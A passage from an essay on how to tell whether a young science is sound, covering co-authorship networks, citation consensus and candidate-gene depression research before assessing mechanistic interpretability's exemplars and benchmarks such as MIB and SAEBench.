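String theory, which describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, reached this point at 915 authors. Its E_i is 0.09 and its α is 1.36. Since 915^0.36 is about 11.6, the formula gives an average of 2 × 0.09 × 11.6, or about 2.1 links per author. The actual average was 2.0. At this α, each doubling of the number of authors raises the average by about 28%. The formula can be much less accurate in small networks. Research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, reached the transition at only 61 authors. The formula gives an average of 5.0 links at that size, but the actual average was 2.0.

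Across the nine fields, α ranged from 1.05 for H5N1 bird flu to 1.38 for cosmological inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. The one exception comes from an earlier study of eight fields, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), which measured an α of 0.99 for cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature in simple laboratory equipment. Cold fusion had 871 papers and 1,637 authors by 2005, but its authors never joined into one large cluster. The published version of that study, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009), says that pathological fields "seemingly, never undergo this transition", though cold fusion was the only such field in its sample.

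### Density and truth

The cold fusion result is weaker evidence than it looks because its α mostly describes what happened after experiments had discredited the claim. Two chemists in Utah announced cold fusion in March 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and most scientists had lost interest by the end of that year, but the 2008 study counted papers up to 2005. We cannot tell from this α whether the network would have given an early warning.

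Rapid growth is no better a guide to whether a science is sound. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) describes how an exciting report can draw in many scientists, who publish more and more papers until they fail to confirm the finding. This happened with cold fusion and with polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated water. But research on carbon nanotubes, which are real, also grew very rapidly after a single discovery.

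A low α may only mean that a field is young. Quantum computing did not grow denser until the mid-1990s, when new algorithms gave its researchers a common framework. A measurement in 1993 would have shown much the same pattern as in cold fusion. Bird flu research also has a low α, though the virus certainly exists. Its α is 1.05 ± 0.03 and cold fusion's is 0.99 ± 0.02, so the two ranges almost touch. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that public alarm drove bird flu research before the field had developed its own concepts.

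A high α doesn't show that a theory is true, either. String theory's network became much better connected after 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that one version of the theory avoids a mathematical inconsistency that had threatened it. Their result gave physicists a great deal to work on together. No experiment has confirmed string theory. It may still be right, but its α of 1.36 is evidence about how string theorists work, and would be the same if the theory were wrong. Research on cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe that nobody has observed, has a higher α (1.21) than research on carbon nanotubes (1.17), which companies manufacture.

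Some of the variation in α may have little to do with ideas. The theoretical physics fields had higher values than the biomedical ones, and Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral jobs are part of the reason. Young biomedical researchers stay about a third longer in each post than physicists do, so they move between institutions less often and meet fewer new co-authors. A field can also grow denser because its teams get bigger, even if the teams never work with each other, since a paper with 3 authors creates 3 links and a paper with 25 creates 300.

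Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the idea on many more cases. They used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, into 50 topics. In 22 topics the authors formed a dense central cluster, as the earlier work predicted, and in 9 they formed hardly any cluster. Some of the exceptions came from gaps in the data. Research on the mechanical properties of materials, for example, had a large cluster only in a database with better coverage of experiments. The result also depends on assuming that links between co-authors never expire. When Citron and Way let links expire after a few years, the large clusters in some topics formed much more slowly or did not form. They warn that a field without a large cluster may still be well established.

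### Consensus in citations

People can collaborate without agreeing, so a measure of agreement might be more informative. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) wanted a measure that did not rely on experts, who may have a stake in the dispute. They collected the papers on a single question, such as whether sunlight causes cancer, and linked each paper to those it cites. An algorithm then divided the papers into communities whose members mostly cite one another.

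The score, called modularity, is the share of citations that stay inside communities minus the share that would stay inside if papers cited each other at random. With two communities of equal size, random citation would keep half of all citations inside. If the two never cite each other, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If 55% of citations stay inside, it is 0.05. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) explains that Shwed and Bearman calculated the score over a moving window of years and adjusted it for the number of papers. They took a fall to a steady low level as a sign of consensus.

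According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Shwed and Bearman tested the method on six claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They also tested it on two questions they classed as contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three patterns. Climate researchers settled their early disputes quickly and moved on to new questions. Smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to old ones. In research on autism and vaccines, the score stayed flat while scientists answered irrelevant criticism from outside.

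The smoking network showed strong divisions in the 1970s, although the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. According to interviews, the divisions came from scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. A dispute that the method finds in this literature may therefore reflect something other than doubt about the main claim.

In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) similarly objected that the communities may be specialised subfields, whose members ignore each other because they work on different problems. Some citations are also hostile, and treating even a small proportion of them as negative changes the communities considerably. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the communities were for, and that labelling citations as friendly or hostile would take expert judgement, which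 the method was supposed to avoid. This is a fair reason for leaving the labels out, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Even a correct reading of the score shows only that researchers agree, not what they agree on. adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 publications to see whether scientists agreed about how children of same-sex couples fare, a question that had come before the US Supreme Court. The score fell sharply between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s and then stayed low, indicating agreement. But they had to read the most-cited papers to find that scientists agreed these children do as well as others. They also warn that consensus is not the same as correctness and can change.

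Another measure counts conceptual cores, which are tight groups of terms that often appear together in abstracts. In *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022) found that physics subfields with fewer cores used more words such as "agree" and "support" when discussing earlier work. But between 1992 and 2016 the number of cores fell by about half in psychology and related fields and rose by at least three-quarters in every branch of physics. Most of the new physics cores were small, so physics was not necessarily fragmenting. Still, nobody would conclude from these trends that psychology was becoming sounder than physics.

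### Genes for depression

Cold fusion collapsed within months. The search for depression genes lasted decades and looked much more like a working science.

From the 1990s, many researchers studied candidate genes, which they chose in advance for what the genes seemed to do in the brain. The choices were sensible. Depression runs in families, for example, and common antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between brain cells. The gene for this protein comes in a long and a short version. The basic method was easy to copy. Researchers recruited people with and without depression, then checked whether either version was more common among the patients.

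In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 people they had followed in New Zealand, stressful events led to depression more often in those with the short version of the gene. Their study became an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, and other groups repeated its design with different genes and kinds of stress.

*The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) reports that by 2013 a literature search returned more than 1,500 articles, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups agreed. The usual way to resolve conflicts was a meta-analysis, which pools data from several studies. Of 26 genes with meta-analyses, 7 had a statistically significant result. But of the five meta-analyses that had compared the two versions of the serotonin transporter gene, only three found a significant difference.

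Across those three results, the estimated effect shrank as the number of patients grew. The meta-analysis with 275 patients estimated that one version raised the odds of depression by 20%, but the figure was 11% with 3,752 patients and 9% with 6,836. Small samples often exaggerate effects because only a large difference can pass a significance test when there are few patients. Most of the samples were far too small. For one serotonin receptor gene, seven pooled studies had a total of 768 patients. Researchers would have needed a sample of about 56,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size those studies suggested.

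Researchers also had many ways to get a positive result by luck. When there is no effect, the usual significance test still gives a positive result 5% of the time. A team that tries ten independent combinations of symptom and type of stress therefore has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) points to modest samples, flexible analysis and implausibly large effects in the older studies.

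In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most-studied genes in samples that ranged from about 62,000 to 443,000 people. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) reports that they found little evidence linking the variants to depression. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. Depression is partly inherited, as the family evidence had suggested, but the inherited risk comes from a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers found them by searching the whole genome in huge samples instead of guessing which genes to test.

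Some researchers kept studying candidate genes. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* (2021) reports no link between depression and any of the six genes, but recommends studying them in more detail.

In 2010, most signs of consolidation would have made this field look sound. Newcomers had a well-known study to copy, and everyone used the same significance test. The warning came from the anomalies, as groups kept failing to repeat each other's results. Researchers could always attribute a failure to different patients or a different measure of stress, so the failures did little to discredit the general approach.

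### The missing failures

We don't know how many fields resemble candidate-gene research, because historians mostly write about fields that succeeded. This makes the signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 young fields are sound and that 18 of those 20 consolidate. A historian who studies only the sound fields will find the signs in 90% of them. If 40 of the 80 unsound fields also consolidate for a while, 58 fields show the signs and only 18 of them, or 31%, are sound. If just 4 of the unsound fields consolidate, 18 of the 22 fields that show the signs, or 82%, are sound. Historians would have to study failed fields too to learn how often the signs indicate a sound one.

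The network studies only slightly improve on this. Bettencourt and Kaiser say that most new research directions are red herrings, yet seven of their eight fields were successes. The one failure, cold fusion, had a sparse network. This is weak evidence that unsound fields in general have sparse networks, because even if half of them had dense ones, a failure picked at random would have a sparse one half the time. Cold fusion also wasn't picked at random. It is famous because it failed quickly and publicly, and an unsound field that lasts long enough to train students and build up a literature may have a very different network.

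### What each sign is evidence for

Shared exemplars, dense co-authorship and low modularity are evidence of social cohesion. Cohesion helps researchers understand, check and build on each other's work, but they can also build on a mistake together. A fall in the number of rival schools is also evidence of cohesion, but it is evidence of truth only if the losing side gave up because of results it had accepted as a fair test. Fast growth shows little except that many people find a subject exciting.

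Standard tests and recognised anomalies can be evidence of truth. Passing a test is strong evidence for a theory if a false theory would probably have failed it. The candidate-gene researchers' test was poor by this standard, because small samples and flexible analysis made it easy for a false hypothesis to pass and a true one to fail. Brain-imaging researchers have had similar trouble with false positives. An anomaly is most useful when researchers have said beforehand what would count against their theory, so that they can't explain it away. Successful new predictions, which Lakatos asked for, are a better guide to truth than any of the social signs.

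None of these network studies covers interpretability, and extending them to it would require care with the data. Journal databases may miss several of the field's best-known papers, which appeared on company websites or discussion forums. Some of these papers also have long author lists, which would raise the number of links whether or not the groups behind them work together. A better way to judge interpretability is to look at what its researchers share and how hard their tests are to pass.

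## Does interpretability have a paradigm and shared worked examples?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they have a paradigm, but they broadly agree on which worked examples a newcomer should study. The disagreement is partly about how to define "paradigm", so the examples are more informative.

### An inherited paradigm

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey disputes the common view that interpretability has no paradigm yet. He argues that the field had one from the start, because it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition that explains thinking using networks of simple units.

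Mechanistic interpretability has close parallels in neuroscience and connectionism. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that one representation can involve many neurons, and that several representations can share neurons. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied single neurons in a cat's visual cortex by looking for the patterns that excited them most. Interpretability researchers similarly collect the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. They also switch off part of a network to learn what it does, as neuroscientists do when they cool or burn a patch of brain. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported a similar finding, an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

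Sharkey's two waves are smaller paradigms inside this inherited one. Polysemantic neurons caused the crisis that ended the first wave, although neuroscientists had been reporting similar cells since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began when researchers borrowed another idea from neuroscience, sparse coding, which is the basis of SAEs. Sharkey traces the second wave's present crisis partly to the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature.

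Several commenters on the post were unconvinced. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that the borrowed ideas date from decades when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that almost every science experiments by increasing or decreasing something. Another asked what to call a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the problems that matter, if not "pre-paradigmatic". A third suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms".

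Much of this disagreement is about words. Sharkey agrees that the inherited paradigm is unsatisfying, and he accepts that "pre-paradigmatic" is fair if interpretability is treated as a branch of machine learning. When Adam Shai asked what researchers should do differently if the field does have a paradigm, Sharkey was not sure that the question made much difference to what they should do. The label also matters less because Kuhn, in his postscript, allows even early schools to have paradigms.

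The underlying disagreement is about whether the inherited framework helps researchers solve their problems. Sharkey attributes computational neuroscience's slow progress to the difficulty of experimenting on brains. If that is the whole reason, interpretability should do much better, because its researchers can read and edit every weight. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on a simulated computer chip that they could observe completely as it ran three old video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found that some were needed by only one game. These transistors did general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, but a naive researcher might conclude that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". So complete access isn't enough if researchers look for the wrong kind of part.

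Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem when they look for a direction that represents a concept and don't find one. The framework gives them little help in telling whether the data were poor or the network stores the concept in another way. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still needs a clearer account of what the units of computation are. Sharkey's critics are right about this, even if his account of the history is correct.

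### Induction heads

Kuhn thought researchers learn a framework mainly from shared worked examples, and interpretability has some. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, includes exercises on induction heads, the indirect-object circuit and networks that learn modular addition.

Induction heads are the simplest of these. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that contains attention heads as well as neurons. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information to the current position, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights.

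*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes attention-only transformers with at most two layers. In the two-layer models, it identifies pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions the name Kowalski, which the model splits into "Kow" and "alski", and "Kow" later appears again. A head in the first layer has already given each token a record of the token before it, so "alski" carries the record "comes after Kow". At the second "Kow", a head in the second layer, called the induction head, gives a high weight to tokens with that record and copies "alski", making it a more likely prediction. The induction head needs a record from an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model can't have one.

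The explanation also implies that if a random string of tokens appears twice in a prompt, a model with induction heads should predict the second copy well, even though knowledge of language doesn't help. Models do predict it well, and researchers now routinely use repeated random tokens to find these heads.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made a larger claim, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The team studied 34 transformers and measured how well each one used earlier text by comparing its predictions of the 500th token with its predictions of the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the team changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement too. In small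 attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed most of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the improvement coincided with the formation of induction heads.

Later work has narrowed that claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested 12 language models on tasks the models had to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mostly on heads other than induction heads. These heads carry a summary of the task, and many of them had been induction heads earlier in training. Large models still contain the mechanism found in 2021, but it explains less of what they do than researchers had hoped.

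### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied similar methods to GPT-2 small, a real language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one in more than 99% of cases.

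The team traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together implement a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Some heads, including induction heads, respond to the second "John" because the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

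To find each step, the researchers ran the model on two versions of a sentence with different names, replaced part of one run with the matching part of the other, and measured the effect on the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. This logarithm averaged 3.56 for the whole model (a ratio of about 35 to 1) and about 3.10 for the 26 heads alone (about 22 to 1). So the circuit reproduced 87% of the original value, though such figures depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model.

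Two findings did not fit the simple rule. Disabling the name movers lowered the measure by only about 5%, because backup heads took over, and a few other heads pushed against the correct answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of these opposing heads in *Copy Suppression*. Across ordinary text, it lowers the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the passage, and this accounts for about 77% of the head's effect. This is normal science in Kuhn's sense, because the exemplar left a puzzle that other researchers could solve with much the same methods.

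Researchers also copied the method. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used it in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* to explain how the same model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the search for circuits and checked their results against circuits that people had already found by hand.

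*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence that the circuit is more than a description of one sentence pattern. It studied the larger GPT-2 medium and found that the model used 78% of the same heads for a task about the colours of objects as for the name task. The model was poor at the colour task, and the circuit suggested a reason: the heads that should have steered it away from the wrong colours were not doing so. Making four heads behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Nobody had built the original explanation to fit the colour task, so the result is a successful prediction of the kind that Lakatos asked for, though it concerns a narrow task in a small model.

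### Networks that do arithmetic

If interpretability can explain anything completely and correctly, it should be able to explain a tiny network trained on a mathematical task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do clock arithmetic with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs, and at first it memorised those and failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rose suddenly.

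The trained network places each number a on a circle, at an angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network then combines the two positions using a school trigonometry formula:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It uses the matching formula for the sine, and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

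The right answer for c gets the highest score, 1. With k = 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too close to 1. With k = 52, they score −0.97, but other wrong answers score close to 1. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five. The researchers could also watch this method develop during training. It grew steadily for a long time before accuracy jumped, so the sudden improvement came from a gradual change inside the network.

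*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second method, in which some networks average the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that gives the right answer, 4. But the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network that averages should therefore be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle, while the confidence of one that multiplies should not depend on how far apart they are. The team found both patterns, and a small change in how attention worked switched a network from one method to the other.

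Researchers disagree about how different the two methods are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. Both descriptions could be right, since two programs can differ line by line and still implement the same algorithm.

A sharper dispute concerns groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must identify the single shuffle c that has the same effect as doing both. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices (grids of numbers), multiply them, and score each candidate c by a number computed from the matrix for "do both shuffles, then undo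 c". For one common choice of matrices, that number is the count of cards that end up where they started, minus one. The right answer returns all five cards to their starting positions and scores 4, while the best wrong answer returns three and scores 2.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and disagreed with the matrix explanation. They found neurons that sort shuffles into classes, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place, and no sign that the network multiplied matrices. A network that follows individual cards can count how many of them c sends to the correct place, and that count is always exactly one more than the matrix score. Both explanations can therefore match the network's outputs, so checking the outputs can't show which is right.

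Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and they set a harder test. A detailed enough explanation should yield a proof that the network reaches some minimum accuracy, without trying every input. For shuffles of five cards, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time that trying every input would take. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

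To the field's credit, researchers could make progress on this dispute by doing more work on the networks. But that took more than a year for networks with one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, and more than half of the networks still lacked a strong guarantee. An explanation of one behaviour in a large language model gets far less checking, so mistakes of the same kind would be much harder to notice.

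### The car hidden among the dogs

An older exemplar, the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons, has held up less well. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who found it in 2019, inferred that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across those neurons for later layers to read. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition in a real network, and others repeated the example. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, for instance, reproduces the diagram to show what polysemantic neurons look like.

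In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He reports that nothing later in the network reads the supposed pattern. He also says it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone describes the new interpretation in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including the fronts of cars and the faces of dogs. Researchers made the mistake partly because they used to study neurons by generating an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include far more dogs than cars, so these images tended to look like dogs. Cammarata's team traced the circuit's connections, cut some of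 them, and found that the signal helps the model recognise both cars and dogs. They also re-examined the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that it detects V shapes.

Cammarata then asked whether InceptionV1 has to be hard to interpret. When he first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the retrained version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many types of car. The smaller networks did not combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

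Leiphone describes an even harsher test, in which he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable but broad, and one covered curves that ten separate detectors had previously handled. This is not what we would expect if networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated features into the same neuron.

These are good experiments because they could have supported the superposition hypothesis and didn't, but they have limits. The retrained InceptionV1 is a different network, so it shows that a network of this size can be legible but not what the original was doing. Elhage and colleagues' toy models store extra features only when each feature is rarely active, and curves are common in photographs, so the ten-neuron layer may be a poor place to look for superposition. The results also depend on how strictly one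 judges an interpretation. According to Leiphone, the V-shape neuron responds to fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat. A description that broad is convincing only if someone can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new images.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides older evidence against Cammarata's view. It applied SAEs to the early layers of the original network. The SAEs found curve detectors for angles that had no neuron of their own, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. The extra curve detectors are compatible with Cammarata's view, since neurons for neighbouring angles could jointly represent the angles between them without mixing unrelated things, but the split neurons are harder to reconcile with it. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's own comparison the SAE features responded several times more broadly than the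 neurons did, so an explanation still has to account for both sets of results.

Most of the published replies are about other parts of the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a news report, collects three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) offers new measurements, but of language models. None of these four replies defends the original reading of the car circuit.

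The failure of its most famous example does not refute superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that plainly show it, and that result still stands. But the failure removes a much-cited reason to think that large networks do it in the same way. This matters because so much later work assumed that researchers must untangle a network before they can study it.

The error lasted seven years even though anyone could download the network. Other researchers reran the induction-head tests on new models and reused the indirect-object circuit on new tasks, and in doing so they found gaps in the original accounts. They did much less of this with the car circuit. People cited it as an illustration, which they could do for years without finding out that it was wrong.

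## Does interpretability have standard tests that settle disputes?

A test can settle a dispute only if both sides accept it, the results can be checked against an independently known answer or an observable outcome, and a wrong theory is unlikely to pass by luck. DARPA's speech recognition contests met these conditions. Entrants agreed to the scoring, people knew which words were on the recordings, and a bad program could not produce an accurate transcript by guessing. Interpretability researchers find the second condition hardest to meet because nobody knows the true features or circuits of a large language model.

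Between January and April 2025, three teams published benchmarks that address this problem. AxBench tests whether methods can control a model, SAEBench measures the quality of SAEs, and MIB tests whether methods can find the parts of a model that perform a particular task.

### Finding circuits

In the first half of their benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods that search for circuits automatically. The tasks are the indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Scores depend on a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit:

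f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer, and "nothing" means that researchers have replaced every signal. If m is 4 for the whole model and 0 for nothing, a circuit with an m of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

Larger circuits usually keep more of the behaviour, so MIB tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of its two scores is the average distance between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 and the best methods score 0.02 or 0.03. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate how much replacing the signal on each connection would change the output. Another method, information flow routes, looks for similar vectors along a path and makes no interventions. On the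 same task in Llama 3.1, it scores 0.83, worse than random circuits (0.74).

Mueller and colleagues take these clear differences as evidence of real progress. They also tested the methods more directly by training a small model to contain a known circuit and measuring how reliably each method ranks the true connections above the others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. The method with the best overall faithfulness scored 0.71, as did information flow routes, while a method closely related to the first scored 0.81. One small model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the methods that find the most faithful circuits are not always the best at finding the correct ones.

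### When faithfulness misleads

Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Imagine a network in which component A supplies 3 of the 4 points in m and component B supplies 1. The network multiplies A's output by a signal G, which comes from elsewhere and equals 1 on every normal prompt. We compare two circuits of the same size, one containing only A and the other only B.

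If we replace the outside signals with those from another prompt, G is still 1, and the A circuit has a faithfulness of 0.75 and the B circuit 0.25. If we replace the outside signals with zeros, A's output is multiplied by 0. The A circuit then scores 0 and the B circuit still scores 0.25, so the B circuit looks better even though B contributes much less to the output in the intact network.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect context distortion and shows that it happens in practice. The researchers took circuits that had already been worked out and swapped some connections for others to make altered versions of the same size. They then compared the altered circuits in pairs, checking whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. For the task of completing a year with a later one, zero replacement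 ranked 53% of the pairs wrongly. In those pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts by an average of 26 percentage points. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, only 4% of the rankings were wrong.

The team also compared circuits found by four automatic methods. Between 13% and 24% of the rankings were wrong, depending on the method, on four tasks in ordinary language models using signals from other prompts. To test whether context distortion was responsible, the team chose 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

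The results for zero replacement are hard to explain away. Those for replacement from other prompts, which is closest to what MIB does, are less serious. In the wrongly ranked pairs from automatic methods, the more faithful circuit was only about one or two percentage points worse. Some of these errors may arise because faithfulness compares all the model's output probabilities, while the behaviour measure uses only its final answers, on a different set of 100 prompts. The behaviour measure isn't neutral either, because a circuit needs some outside signals to run, and Geng and colleagues took those from other prompts too. They also allowed up to 50 attempts to correct each pair.

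MIB's large gaps, such as the one between 0.03 and 0.75, therefore deserve more trust than the small gaps between its leading methods. In the imaginary network, one could also argue that G belongs in the circuit. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should look for such supporting signals and test whether the circuit should include their sources.

### Finding what a model keeps track of

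The second half of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a 1. If a model does this too, researchers should be able to replace its carried digit with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, and make it answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect. A wrong hypothesis is unlikely to pass this test by luck, because the swap has to produce a particular wrong answer.

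The table gives results for the model Gemma-2, averaged over its layers.

| Value to find | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a simple multiple-choice question | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Carried digit in addition | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) unsurprisingly leads, because it learns directions that make the swaps work for a given hypothesis. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, because the team used the same procedure to select from both. SAE features were generally no better than neurons and sometimes clearly worse. This counts against a main reason for using SAEs, that their features are supposed to be better units of explanation than neurons. However, the result covers only a few variables and publicly available SAEs,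 and improved SAEs might do better.

No method found the carried digit in Gemma-2. The methods may have failed, or the model may not carry digits as people do, and we cannot tell which from the score.

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a contest on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose measured effects were unstable. Entrants also made substantial gains in locating intermediate values by using nonlinear methods, which can search for patterns more complicated than directions.

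### Measuring sparse autoencoders

Researchers used to judge a new SAE design mainly by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could score perfectly on this measure without explaining anything, by storing a separate entry for every possible activation and rebuilding each one with a single active feature.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One measure tests whether a single feature is enough to recognise a concept that people have labelled. Another detects unexplained gaps, such as a feature for words beginning with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them. The team found that how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations was a poor guide to its other qualities. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, rebuilt activations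 slightly less well than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures.

Two of those five measures have since failed an audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench. The first, spurious correlation removal, uses a classifier that has learned to recognise a profession from biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men. Researchers delete the SAE features most closely tied to gender and check how much of the bias disappears. In the second, targeted probe perturbation, they delete the features for one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work.

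Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices in the test. With 50 features deleted, the perturbation score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse.

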